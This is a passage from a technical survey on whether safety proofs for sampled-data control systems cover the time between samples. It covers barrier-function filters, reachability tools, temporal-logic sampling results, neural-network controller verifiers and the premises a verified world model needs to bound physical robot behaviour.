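where α is increasing with α(0) = 0, and Tα(h) is at most h inside the safe set. If the prediction were exact, a safe state would always lead to a safe state at the next sample. Because it is not, they prove practical safety instead. For every distance R > 0, all sufficiently short periods have a set that contains the safe set, extends at most R beyond it, and is forward invariant at the samples. A system that starts safe is then never more than R outside the safe set when the controller takes a reading.

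The theorem requires one-step consistency near the safe set. It also requires h to have a Lipschitz constant that does not depend on T, and to fall clearly below zero outside the safe set, so that a slightly negative h means the state is close to the set. The proof uses the fact that the filter's condition makes the predicted h rise outside the set. Far enough outside, this rise is larger than the model's error.

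With a linear α, one can calculate how far outside that is. Suppose the model's error lowers h by at most e in each step, and αT is at most 1. Then the true value satisfies

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − αT) h(xₖ) − e,

and if h starts at or above −e/(αT), it stays there. With an error of 1 mm per step, T = 0.1 s and α = 1 per second, the system can be up to 10 mm outside at the samples, ten times the error of a single step. For the Euler model e is proportional to T², so halving T halves the violation. For the midpoint rule on a smooth plant, halving T reduces it to a quarter. A designer who knows e can instead add it to the right-hand side of the filter's condition, which keeps h at or above zero at every sample.

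By the T²/8 rule, motion between samples adds at most MT²/8 to the error at the samples, as long as the second derivative of h has a bound M that does not grow as T shrinks. With an Euler model, the error at the samples is then the larger of the two once T is small enough.

The choice of model also determines whether the filter can work at all. In an Euler model of the pendulum, the torque changes the predicted speed but not the predicted angle, so no choice of torque affects whether the prediction meets a limit on the angle. The midpoint rule includes the torque's effect on the angle. Taylor and colleagues show which order of Runge-Kutta model makes the input appear in the prediction while keeping the filter's optimization problem convex.

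The filter was tested on simulated inverted pendulums. The single pendulum had three safe sets, including |θ| ≤ 1 rad, and the double pendulum's two angles had to stay within a circle. Each set was tested with 11 sampling periods, from 0.05 to 0.5 s for the single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 s for the double, in 10 s simulations from hundreds of starting states. The largest distance from the safe set decreased once the sampling period was short enough, as the theorem predicts.

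One starting state shows how far the pendulum can pass the limit between samples. In the grid for |θ| ≤ 1 rad, this state has the pendulum exactly at the limit and moving outwards at 5 rad/s. The filter accepts it as safe and applies just enough torque to bring the pendulum back to 1 rad at the next sample. At T = 0.05 s, this takes an angular acceleration of about −200 rad/s², and the pendulum swings about 0.06 rad (3.6°) past the limit before returning. At T = 0.5 s, it swings about 0.6 rad past. Some overshoot is unavoidable from this state, because no finite torque can stop a moving pendulum instantly.

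The required torque also grows roughly as 1/T, as in the cart example. Taylor and colleagues' proof that Runge-Kutta models are one-step consistent assumes a controller that stays bounded as T shrinks, so it does not cover this start. The midpoint model is still accurate here because the torque adds directly to the pendulum's angular acceleration. If the input's effect varied with the state, a designer would have to check the model's accuracy separately.

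## Do verification tools check the time between steps?

Some verification tools report a system as safe after checking its states only at the time steps. Others also cover every instant between steps, and a few can do either, depending on a setting. All of them label the result "verified", so a reader has to find out which times the proof covers.

### Reachable sets

Because the starting state and the disturbances are usually uncertain, many tools work with sets of states instead of single trajectories. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, and checks whether it overlaps the forbidden region. For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + u, where u can take any value in a set U, it uses a recurrence:

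Xₖ₊₁ = ΦXₖ ⊕ V, with Φ = e^(Aδ).

Here δ is the step length, which may be much shorter than the controller's sampling period. ΦXₖ is the set of states obtained by applying the matrix Φ to each state in Xₖ, V contains the possible effects of the input over one step, and ⊕ adds every member of one set to every member of the other.

*Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2018) uses this recurrence in two ways. In discrete time, X₀ is the set of starting states, the input stays constant during each step, and Xₖ covers the states at time kδ only. In dense time, X₀ has to cover every state that the system can pass through between time 0 and δ. A state at time kδ + s, where 0 ≤ s ≤ δ, has evolved for k steps from a state in X₀, so Xₖ covers the whole interval from kδ to (k + 1)δ. Together, these sets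 form a reach tube.

If S is the set of starting states, the enlarged first set is the convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains both) of

S and ΦS ⊕ δU ⊕ E.

The hull includes the straight line from each starting state to its predicted end state. The box E allows for the true path being curved and for the error from approximating the input's effect by δU. For short steps, E's half-widths are about δ²/2 times the largest possible entries of A²x and Au. In dense time, V is also δU plus the part of E that comes from the input.

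The cart from the first section starts 0.1 m from the line and moves towards it at 1 m/s, so its initial state (p, v) is (0.1, −1). It accelerates away from the line at 2 m/s² for one second. With δ = 1 s, the discrete-time analysis produces the states (0.1, −1) and (0.1, 1). Both are 0.1 m from the line, so the answer is "safe".

For the dense-time analysis, A² is zero and Au is (2, 0), so E extends 1 m in either direction in position and has no width in velocity. The predicted end state is (−0.9, 1), and the first set is a triangle with corners (0.1, −1), (−1.9, 1) and (0.1, 1). The triangle contains the cart's true path, which goes 0.15 m past the line, but also many states that the cart never reaches. The result therefore can't be "safe", but the set doesn't prove a violation either. With δ = 0.1 s, E shrinks to 1 cm in either direction, and the set for the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 s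 contains only positions between −0.26 and −0.14 m. These are all past the line, so the result is a definite "unsafe".

### What the enlargement costs

The enlarged sets may overlap the forbidden region even if the system is safe. The usual remedy is to shorten the steps. Bogomolov and colleagues tested their method on standard engineering models over 20 time units, using 4,000 steps in discrete time. In dense time, they shortened the steps until the proof succeeded, which took 400,000 steps for a model of a beam.

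Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, reduced the computation needed by shortening the steps only where the proof requires it. They first compute the enlarged set for a very short step. The hull of this set and its image one step later covers an interval twice as long, and repeating this covers each further doubling of the step. The analysis starts with the longest step and halves it whenever the resulting set is not entirely safe. After four steps without a reduction, it tries a step twice as long.

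The table gives computing times in seconds. The last two columns come from the 2026 study, which used a newer computer:

| Model (number of variables) | Steps only, 2018 | All times, 2018 | All times, 2018 method rerun | All times, adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDE (84) | 22.2 | 1,030 | 322 | 0.04 |
| Heat (200) | 4.23 | 14.8 | 4.71 | 0.18 |
| Beam (384) | 6.97 | 857 | 343 | 4.44 |
| MNA1 (578) | 19.7 | 287 | 123 | 2.57 |

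For the heat model, the adaptive method needed 28 steps instead of 20,000. This required building the longer covers by doubling, which worked with steps of up to 1.024 time units. When Bjørn and colleagues instead calculated the enlargement for each step length from scratch, the proof failed even with steps of at most 0.002.

If the adaptive method fails at its shortest step, a fixed-step analysis with that step would have failed too. The adaptive method's disadvantage is that it computes the reach tube only as precisely as one property requires, so a new property needs a new analysis. But these results weaken the argument that checking all times takes too much computation, at least for linear plants.

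Step length can also make a discrete-time proof misleading. Bogomolov and colleagues could not verify two of their nine models in discrete time with the usual step, but could with a longer one. Longer steps have the legitimate advantage of accumulating less approximation error, because there are fewer of them. But they also leave fewer instants to check, so a proof that succeeds only with long steps deserves suspicion.

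### States that a held input can keep safe

Reachability analysis of this kind checks a given controller or a given range of inputs. A designer may instead want to find the states from which some controller could keep the plant safe. The set of these states is called the viability kernel. For a sampled-data system, the calculation must require safety at every instant while allowing the input to change only at the samples.

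One can build the kernel step by step. Let S₀ be the safe set, and let Sⱼ₊₁ be the set of safe states from which some admissible input, held for a whole period, keeps the plant safe throughout that period and leaves it in Sⱼ at the end. The plant can stay safe for j periods from any state in Sⱼ, and indefinitely if Sⱼ₊₁ equals Sⱼ.

Neither a continuous-time nor a discrete-time kernel is a safe substitute. For example, suppose the cart has to stay between two lines 0.4 m apart, and it is 0.25 m from the left line and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The acceleration limit is still 2 m/s² and the sampling period is still one second.

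| Analysis | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time | Safe | The cart brakes fully for half a second, stops at the line and stays there |
| Discrete time | Safe | Accelerations of 1.5 and then −0.5 m/s² give sampled distances of 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25 m |
| Sampled data | Unsafe | No sequence of held inputs keeps the cart between the lines |

Full braking is the only held input that keeps the cart from crossing the left line, but it lasts the whole second, so the cart stops halfway through and then accelerates back. At the next sample it is again 0.25 m from the left line, now moving right at 1 m/s. It needs 0.25 m to stop but has only 0.15 m of room. The continuous-time answer relies on changing the input at half a second, which the controller cannot do. The discrete-time answer does not account for the cart going 8 cm past the left line between samples when it brakes at 1.5 m/s².

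Disturbances widen the difference between continuous and sampled control. In *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) compute kernels for a controller that can respond to a disturbance arbitrarily fast. Suppose a boat can set its own velocity to anything up to 1 m/s in either direction, and a current of up to 1 m/s pushes it along the same line. With continuous control, the boat can cancel the current and stay in a channel of any width. If it can change its velocity only every 0.1 s, the channel has to be at least 0.2 m wide, because between changes the current can push the boat up to 0.1 m in either direction.

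*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* gives a method for computing a subset of the sampled-data kernel over a finite time. Faster sampling is not always an option; the paper mentions clinical trials in which a controller could give insulin only every 30 minutes. The method starts from a state known to be in the kernel, picks a random direction, and searches along it for the farthest state from which it can find a safe sequence of held inputs. It repeats this for many directions and takes the convex hull of the states it found. The hull lies inside the kernel because the plant is linear and the constraints are convex, so a weighted average of safe trajectories is also safe under the same weighted average of their inputs.

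To cover the time between samples, the method requires each sampled state to be at least MT from the edge of the safe set, where M is an upper bound on how fast the state can change. This margin can be larger than necessary because the state includes velocity. If the cart's speed is at most 1 m/s and M is the largest rate of change of any component of the state, the acceleration limit makes M equal to 2. At T = 0.01 s, the method then requires a 2 cm margin at each line, although the cart can move only 1 cm between samples. However, the method can handle many dimensions. It was demonstrated on a flight-control problem with 12 state variables, whereas methods that divide the state space into a grid have traditionally been limited to fewer than five.

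### When a temporal formula carries over

A requirement may involve deadlines as well as a region to avoid. Metric temporal logic can express statements such as "the valve is open at some moment between 2 and 5 seconds from now". Such a statement may be true of the samples but false of the continuous signal.

Furia and Rossi (2018), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, limit how quickly the propositions can change. Every stretch during which all their truth values stay the same must contain a closed interval at least one sampling period long, so it includes a sample. If a proposition p is true at every sample, it is therefore true at all times, because any stretch in which it was false would have included a sample.

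Deadlines need a further adjustment. Suppose the sampling period is one second, and p is true up to and including 2 s, false until 6 s, and true from then on. The statement "p is true at some moment between 2 and 5 seconds from now" is correct at time 0 because p is true at 2 s, and correct at 1 s because p is true at 6 s. But it is false at 0.5 s, because p is false throughout the interval from 2.5 to 5.5 s.

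Furia and Rossi therefore widen the interval for "at some moment" and shrink it for "throughout", in both cases by one period at each end. In the example, the samples then guarantee that p is true at some moment between 1 and 6 seconds from now. If the samples show that p is true throughout the period from 2 to 5 seconds from now, the continuous signal is guaranteed to satisfy p from 3 to 4 seconds from now. Their theorem covers formulas without nested temporal operators. The "until" operator needs a slightly larger adjustment.

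The condition suits valves and switches that stay in each position for a minimum time, but it often fails for limits on smooth motion. The cart in the first section violates it because the cart spends 0.77 s past the line, less than the sampling period of one second. Faster sampling does not solve this in general, because shallow crossings can be arbitrarily short. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², a crossing 1 cm deep lasts 0.2 s and one a micrometre deep lasts 2 ms.

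Fainekos and Pappas use a margin instead. Suppose a formula contains no negations and each of its propositions states that some function h is at least zero. They replace each h ≥ 0 with h ≥ m, where m is at least as large as any drop in h that the samples could miss. If the stricter formula is true of the samples, the original is true of the continuous signal, again after an adjustment to the deadlines. This method allows quick changes in truth value as long as the bound on drops in h is correct. But it can reject safe behaviour. For example, a cart parked 1 mm from the line stays safe but fails the test if m is 1 cm.

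Some results on timed automata suggest that dense-time checks are sometimes unnecessary. A timed automaton is a finite-state machine with clocks that control when it may change state. *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics* (Misra, 2018) summarises when it is enough to check such a machine at whole-number times. For example, it is enough if all the machine's time limits include their endpoints and the requirement is a response within a deadline. An event that must occur strictly between 1 and 2 seconds breaks the first condition, and a whole-number check would miss it because there is no whole number in that range.

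These results work by rounding the times of events while keeping every event in the record. Sampling a plant can miss an event entirely, as it does with the cart's crossing, so these results do not justify checking a moving vehicle only at whole seconds.

### Time-triggered proofs

Differential dynamic logic, the language of the car proofs in the first section, describes the plant by its differential equation, so a proof doesn't have to divide time into steps. The cart and its controller become a short program:

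( choose a; t := 0; { ṗ = v, v̇ = a, ṫ = 1 & t ≤ T } )*

The controller chooses an acceleration a and resets a clock t. The cart then follows its equations of motion for any duration that keeps t at or below T, and the star repeats this sequence any number of times. The safety theorem is that p ≥ 0 at the end of every run of the program. As in the first section, the theorem covers all times because the motion may stop at any moment up to T.

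To prove it, one needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true through every repetition and implies safety. For a cart approaching the line, 4p ≥ v² works, since it means that full braking at 2 m/s² can stop the cart in time. During full braking, the difference between the two sides changes at the rate

d/dt (4p − v²) = 4v − 2v · 2 = 0.

The difference 4p − v² stays constant during braking, so if 4p is at least v² when braking starts, p remains at or above zero throughout. The proof doesn't need a formula for the trajectory or a limit on T. For a weaker acceleration a, the difference changes at the rate 2v(2 − a), which is negative while the cart is approaching the line. The controller may choose such an acceleration if the invariant will still be true at the end of the period or when the cart stops, whichever comes first. The cart that started 0.1 m from the line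 at 1 m/s doesn't meet the invariant, because 4p is 0.4 and v² is 1, so the proof excludes this start.

Adding one test to the program after the motion removes the coverage between samples. The test discards every run with t ≠ T, so only runs that end at a sample remain. The program still contains the differential equation, but the theorem now guarantees safety only at the samples. Anyone reading such a proof should check for this test.

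Without the test, the proof also covers controllers that run at irregular intervals of up to T, because the next repetition can begin wherever the motion stops. The invariant must then hold at every instant. A strictly periodic controller would only need p ≥ 0 throughout the period and the invariant at the samples. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) for nonlinear systems lists KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, as one of six tools in that category of the 2026 competition.

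### Verifiers of neural-network controllers

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for verification tools, has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. Its standard set-up is a sampled-data system with the network as the controller. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe how the five participating tools treat it:

| Tool | Plant | Neural network's input to the plant |
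|---|---|---|
| CORA | Continuous | Changes only at samples |
| CROWN-Reach | Continuous | Changes only at samples |
| JuliaReach | Continuous | Changes only at samples |
| NNV | Continuous, using CORA for nonlinear plants | Changes only at samples |
| immrax | Continuous | Changes continuously |

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach enclose the plant's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bound on their error. CORA uses sets with polynomial boundaries. All five tools can therefore cover the time between steps, but immrax analyses a different control loop, one without sample-and-hold, so its results apply to a network that reacts at every instant. The cart between two lines shows that a system can be safe with such a controller and unsafe with a sampled one. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute differing results on two of the 12 benchmarks, a pendulum and a rotating body, to this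 difference.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists four tools in the 2026 competition: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. For an immrax result, it is worth checking whether the version used includes the hold on the control input between samples.

Checking continuous motion can be slow or inconclusive. In 2025, CORA could neither prove nor disprove that a simulated spacecraft would keep to its speed limit while docking. The simulated trajectories looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew too large. Verification time also depends on how a network is trained. For one robot navigation task, CORA took 423 s to verify a network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2 s for a network trained on sets of states instead of single states.

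A tool's name doesn't show whether a result covers the time between steps. For example, the 2018 decomposition method in JuliaReach can run in discrete or dense time. Benchmarks can also have continuous and discrete versions. In the competition's pendulum problem, the angle has to stay between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 to 1 s. The continuous version requires this for every real t in that interval, and the discrete version only for steps 10 to 20. The competition's discrete versions also use the Euler model of the plant, so their results can be wrong at the steps as well as between them.

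Some benchmarks are defined only in discrete time. VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, gives the pilot a new instruction every second. The altitude difference to another aircraft must be more than 100 feet after each of the first ten seconds. The model's formula for this difference is exact if the vertical acceleration is constant during each second, but a proof still covers only the end of each second.

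For this benchmark, the gap is small. The vertical acceleration is at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². By the T²/8 rule, the aircraft can come at most about 1.3 feet inside the 100-foot limit between two safe readings on the same side of it. Its vertical speed also stays too low within ten seconds for it to cross the 200-foot band in one step. Guaranteeing 100 feet throughout would therefore require a difference of at least 101.4 feet at each reading.

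A reader judging a claimed result can first check whether the requirement refers to real times t or step numbers k. If it refers to real times, the paper should explain how the method covers an interval, for example with an enlarged first set, a Taylor model with an error bound or a differential equation that may stop at any moment. A plot can also help, because a dense-time analysis produces a connected tube, whereas a discrete-time one produces separate sets. But plotting software may join these sets, so the description of the method is better evidence.

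Whether a tool checks the time between steps matters less when it reports a violation. If the model is exact and the system reaches a forbidden state at a step, the system is unsafe regardless of what happens between steps. CORA first searches for such violations by simulating random runs. If a run breaks the requirement, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis so that a simulation error cannot cause a false alarm.

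## What must a verified discrete-time world model add before its guarantee covers a physical system?

The tools that prove safety between steps start from a differential equation for the plant. A world model that only maps a state and an action to the next state doesn't provide one. A proof about such a model can cover the physical system only if someone bounds the model's one-step error, the plant's motion within a step and the time between updates.

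### A transfer result

Let F(x, u) be the state that the world model predicts one period T after state x under input u, and let k(x) be the input that the verified controller chooses. Suppose that:

- The hold keeps the input constant for the whole period, and the plant's true next state is within ε of F(x, k(x)) for every state x with h(x) ≥ m.
- h changes by at most K per unit of distance.
- The second derivative of h along the plant's motion never exceeds M, and m ≥ MT²/8.
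- A verifier has proved that h(F(x, k(x))) ≥ m + Kε for every state x with h(x) ≥ m.

Then a plant that starts with h at least m is safe at all times.

At the next sample, the true state is within ε of the prediction, so its value of h is at least (m + Kε) − Kε = m. The same argument applies to every later sample. Between two consecutive samples, the straight line joining their values of h stays at or above m. By the T²/8 bound, h falls at most MT²/8 below that line, so h never drops below zero.

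If only a limit V on the rate of change of h is known, the same proof works with m ≥ VT/2. In either case, a tool that checks only the steps of the discrete-time model is sufficient, as long as it uses a stricter threshold.

The errors don't accumulate, because the controller reads the true state at every sample. They can accumulate if a plan runs without new readings. If the model's map can stretch distances by 10% per step, an error of 2 cm per step can grow to about 1.1 m after 20 steps.

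### A robot that updates four times a second

Suppose a mobile robot must avoid a straight wall and h is its distance from the wall, so K = 1. Its controller updates at 4 Hz, and its world model predicts the next position to within 2 cm. The robot's speed is at most 2 m/s and its acceleration at most 4 m/s².

| Bound on the motion | Longest time between updates | Margin m | Required predicted distance, m + Kε |
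|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 s | 25 cm | 27 cm |
| Acceleration | 0.25 s | 3.1 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Acceleration | 0.3 s | 4.5 cm | 6.5 cm |

For a round pillar with a radius of 1 m, sideways motion also adds to M, and the speed bound helps limit how much. Between two safe readings, the robot can get at most 25 cm inside the pillar's outline, so it stays at least 0.75 m from the centre. At that distance, sideways motion adds at most 2²/0.75 = 5.3 m/s² to M, and m rises to 7.3 cm.

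However, the verifier cannot prove its condition for every state with h ≥ m. A robot that is 3.1 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s needs 50 cm to stop. The designer must therefore choose a smaller set of states, for example those from which the robot can still stop in time. The proof still works if every state in this set has h ≥ m and the next state predicted under the controller is always at least ε inside the set. The error bound must then cover the predicted velocity as well as the position.

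### Who can supply each premise

| Premise | Who can supply it | Do the sampled readings reveal a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The input stays constant between updates | Whoever builds the actuators | Not directly, but a log of the actuators' output does |
| The one-step error is at most ε | Whoever derives or tests the world model | Yes, in the states that the plant visits |
| M covers all motion within a step, including disturbances | An engineer who knows the forces and masses | Not reliably |
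| The next update arrives in time | Whoever designs the computer and its network | Yes, if the readings carry time stamps |
| No impact or mode switch breaks the other bounds | An engineer who analyses contacts and modes separately | Not reliably |

An AI agent's action may be a request such as "drive forward 30 cm", which a faster controller inside the robot turns into motor currents that vary within the step. The plant is then the robot together with its inner controller, and ε and M must describe the two together. The hold matters only for the prediction, since the T²/8 bound applies to any input that respects the limit M.

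The error bound has to hold in every state of the verified set, so an average test error of 2 cm is not enough. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery agent that has trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the agent has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified. Choosing the plan the model rates best can make this problem worse, because the planner may favour routes that look safe only because of the model's errors.

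Sensor errors count toward ε too. If the sensor can be off by 1 cm, ε must cover the distance between the true next state and the one predicted from the measured state. The verifier must also allow for every reading the sensor could give.

Testing may show only that the error bound is very likely to hold. Suppose the bound has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step. At 4 Hz, the robot takes 14,400 steps an hour, so the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about 1.4% if failures are independent. Updating ten times as often would make MT²/8 a hundred times smaller, but it would raise this chance to about 13% unless the probability per step also fell.

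A disturbance can begin and end within a step and leave the next reading almost unchanged, so tests of the one-step error may miss it. If people can bump into the robot hard enough to add 2 m/s² to its acceleration, M is 6 m/s² and m is 4.7 cm. If the obstacle is a person, M must also include that person's acceleration. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model describe people by a set of possible behaviours and that the verifier check each one. A limit on how abruptly people can change speed or direction would extend this description to the time between steps.

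### Late updates

Rearranging m ≥ MT²/8 gives the longest time between updates that a margin allows:

T ≤ √(8m/M).

With a margin of 5 cm, the robot could wait 0.32 s. But a late update also affects the prediction. If the model predicts the state after 0.25 s and the update comes after 0.3 s, the robot may have travelled another 10 cm. Counting this as model error raises ε to 12 cm and the required predicted distance from the 6.5 cm in the table to 16.5 cm. The 6.5 cm figure holds only if the model is accurate to 2 cm whenever the update arrives. The verifier then has to check the whole range of possible periods, because the controller has no advance information about which one will occur.

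Control theorists have a similar limit for stability, called the maximum allowable sampling period. It applies to controllers that engineers design in continuous time and then run on a computer. Nešić, Teel and Carnevale, in *Explicit computation of the sampling period in emulation of controllers*, calculate it from two numbers. Between samples, the values that the controller holds drift away from the current ones. L limits how fast this mismatch can grow by itself, and γ measures how strongly it affects the rest of the loop. With r = √|(γ/L)² − 1|, the loop is stable for all periods shorter than

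- arctan(r)/(Lr) if γ > L
- 1/L if γ = L
- arctanh(r)/(Lr) if γ < L.

The periods may vary, as long as none of them reaches this limit.

The plant ẋ = u with u = −2x, from an earlier section, converges for sampling periods below 1 s. Here L is 2 and γ can be as close to 2 as one likes, so the formula guarantees stability for periods below 0.5 s. In Nešić and colleagues' nonlinear example, the formula gives 0.368 s, while simulations suggest that periods up to about 1 s also work. The formula's limits are therefore two to three times lower than necessary in these cases, but they are much closer than two earlier bounds for the same nonlinear example, 0.09 s and 0.14 s.

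The formula guarantees stability but not safety, and it ignores the time that the computer needs to calculate the input.

### Delays

Suppose a new command takes 0.1 s to reach the robot's motors, which carry out the previous command in the meantime. The margin m stays the same because the acceleration limit still applies, but the prediction can be badly wrong. If the old command was full acceleration towards the wall and the new one is full braking, the robot ends the period 16 cm closer to the wall than a model without the delay predicts. This would raise ε from 2 cm to 18 cm.

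If the delay is known, the controller can avoid most of this error by using the command the motors are still carrying out to predict the state the system will be in when the new command takes effect. Singletary and colleagues argue that engineers can usually identify a system's input delay. Engineers commonly design for every delay within some range instead, which makes the controller needlessly cautious.

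Their safety filter counts a state as safe if a backup controller, running with the same hold, can bring the system to a small safe region without violating a constraint on the way. The filter then looks for an input that satisfies the barrier condition in every state the system could reach within one period. If no such input exists, the backup controller takes over. Singletary and colleagues extend this guarantee to known delays and test the method on a simulated Segway. A hardware timer could also trigger such a backup when an update fails to arrive, provided the backup doesn't depend on the same computer.

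Unknown delays are harder to handle. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) uses a filter that predicts the state several steps ahead, assuming the input stays constant, and applies the safety condition to that predicted state. In a simulation of a point mass with a one-step delay that the filter's model left out, looking one step ahead did not prevent violations, but looking three steps ahead did. In a second simulation, the filter's model left out how a two-rotor aircraft tilts. The aircraft broke its limits when the filter looked 0.04 s ahead, but not when it looked 0.1 s ahead for horizontal motion and 0.4 s for vertical motion.

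These simulations are the only evidence for the method under unmodelled delays, because the theory assumes a model without them. Paredes Salazar and colleagues also enforce the constraints only at the samples, and they acknowledge that violations may occur between updates. Looking further ahead can allow larger violations, because the condition covers only the last predicted step and the T²/8 bound is nine times as large over three steps as over one. However, the filter repeats its check at every step, which gives it a chance to correct the course.

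### Impacts and switches

The guarantee needs no extra premise to rule out an impact with the wall itself if ε and M describe how the robot would move without the wall. The transfer result then shows that, without the wall, the robot would never reach the wall's position if m is strictly greater than MT²/8. The real robot moves the same way until it touches the wall, so it never touches it. This argument fails if the error bound comes from tests in which the robot bounced off walls, since a bounce can make the next reading look safe.

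Other impacts can change the robot's velocity abruptly, for example when a wheel hits a kerb. Suppose that one such impact per period can increase ḣ by at most J. It can then lower h between the samples by a further

JT/4.

A jump of 0.2 m/s in velocity adds 1.25 cm to the robot's margin. A reversal, from 2 m/s towards the wall to 2 m/s away from it, is a jump of 4 m/s and adds 25 cm, the same as the margin from the speed bound.

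A mode switch, such as a tyre losing its grip, also affects the prediction. Like M, ε must therefore cover both modes and any step in which the switch happens partway through.

### Why sampled data cannot supply M

Suppose the robot carries a tall mast that sways 10 cm to either side four times a second. A sensor that measures the position of the mast's tip every 0.25 s always measures it at the same point in its swing. If the mast is upright at that point, the position readings are identical to those of a rigid mast. An engineer who calculates m from the robot's acceleration alone gets 3.1 cm, which is 10 cm too small because it omits the sway.

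Recording velocities would reveal this sway, but it does not solve the problem in general. The mass on a spring from an earlier section returns to the same position and velocity after each sampling period if it completes exactly one, two or three oscillations in that time, whatever the held input. All three springs therefore produce identical records of state, action and next state. But from the same start at the rest point, the peak acceleration is twice as large with two oscillations per period as with one, and three times as large with three.

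A learning algorithm given only these records cannot distinguish the springs. Fitting a differential equation to the records does not help either. The fitted equation describes motion between the samples, so one can calculate an M from it, but that M depends on the assumptions behind the fit, such as a bias toward slow, smooth motion, and may be wrong for the actual plant.

Physics can supply the missing information. The robot's acceleration can't exceed the motors' maximum force divided by its mass, whatever the readings show. This works only for the parts the engineer thought of, which may not include the mast. A differential equation derived from physics is better, because the dense-time tools from the previous section can use it to enclose the motion directly.

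Faster sensors also help, and they reduce the need for an accurate M. If a sensor measures the tip of the mast 100 times a second, even a generous guess of 100 m/s² for M leaves at most 1.25 mm unaccounted for between readings. But these data cover only the motions that occurred in the tests, while the guarantee needs a bound for every motion the verified controller could cause.

### A filter for unknown dynamics

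Niu, Zhang and Clark (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, design a safety filter for a plant whose equations are unknown. Their data consist of states, held inputs and next states. They also assume the designer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and bounds on the magnitude of the dynamics within the safe set. The guarantee between samples depends on these assumptions because the data cannot provide it.

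The filter divides the change between two recorded states by the time between them to get an average velocity. By the mean value theorem, each component of the plant's velocity equaled its average at some moment in between. The Lipschitz constants and bounds limit how far the velocity in the present state, under a new input, can differ from that average, which gives a range of possible velocities. The filter accepts an input only if it satisfies the barrier condition at both ends of the range, with a margin for the motion until the next sample.

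Niu and colleagues note that the sampling margin vanishes as the sampling period shrinks, but the uncertainty about the dynamics remains. They expect this uncertainty to disappear as the data fill the safe set. But part of it depends on the time between recorded states, so the states must also be recorded at short intervals.

Their condition is very strict. If h has Lipschitz constant K, the plant's motion can contribute at most K times its speed to ḣ, but the condition subtracts twice that amount. Even with perfect knowledge and instant updates, the filter would therefore make the plant slow down near the boundary, including when the plant is moving away from the boundary. In a simulation with a sampling period of 0.01 s, the filter kept a DC motor's current within its limits. With the motor's coefficients, however, the sampling margin alone is more than 2,000, while h never exceeds 1. The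 filter would need an extremely steep α to accept any input, so the simulation is weak evidence that the method is practical.

### What proposals for verifiable world models ask for

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to err, where feasible, on the side of including too many possibilities. They rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at Level 3, and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws is at Level 4.

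Where M can come from depends on the world model's level. A black-box simulator gives no reliable M. Experts who audit a causal model can check whether it includes the right masses and forces, and at Level 4 one could prove M from the laws of motion. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a system to combine levels, so it could use a stronger model for the robot's own mechanics than for the people around it.

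Even a Level 4 model can miss motion between samples. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction for dynamics that map each state to a probability distribution over states. If one step of that map spans a whole sampling period, the abstraction can be sound and still omit a crossing into an unsafe state within the period.

The model could return two results for each action, the possible next states and a lower bound on h during the step. For the cart that started 0.1 m from its line and commanded full reverse, these would be a next distance of 0.1 m and a lower bound of −0.15 m. The verifier would then require a nonnegative lower bound at every step, which an ordinary discrete-time tool can check. The transfer result is a simple version of this, in which the lower bound is the smaller of the two sampled values minus MT²/8.

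Dalrymple and colleagues also say people should be able to audit the model or monitor its relevant parts while the system runs. For the robot, a timer can detect late updates, and comparing each prediction with the next reading can detect errors larger than ε. Monitoring M requires a faster sensor, such as an accelerometer.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes that language models write world models as programs that a probabilistic model checker can analyse. Agents would keep checking how well these models match the environment, using measures that compare transition probabilities and rewards. These comparisons can help bound the one-step error, but not the motion within a step.

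*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that a world model for critical infrastructure should either predict an action's effect within a certified tolerance or declare that it can't. Its main example is a model of the air temperature in a data centre. The model came with an error bound of a few percent for conditions within the range of its training measurements, and a time limit of tens of seconds, beyond which operators were not to trust its predictions. According to Ghosh, there is not yet an accepted way to give a neural model of a system's dynamics a comparable certificate. A certificate for predictions at the sample times would supply ε. If it also covered every moment between samples, the proof would no longer need M.

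### Leaving out the error between samples

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, include the time between samples in their definition of safety but then allow engineers to ignore it. Their method is meant for regulators deciding whether to approve a finished neural-network controller. It searches for a set of states that the system never leaves at the samples. Such sets usually have irregular shapes, so they train an invertible neural network that maps the set to a cube. A verification tool, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that every state in the cube is still there one sampling period later. This worked for all 45 controllers they tried, which controlled simulated pendulums, poles balanced on carts, and aircraft that take off vertically.

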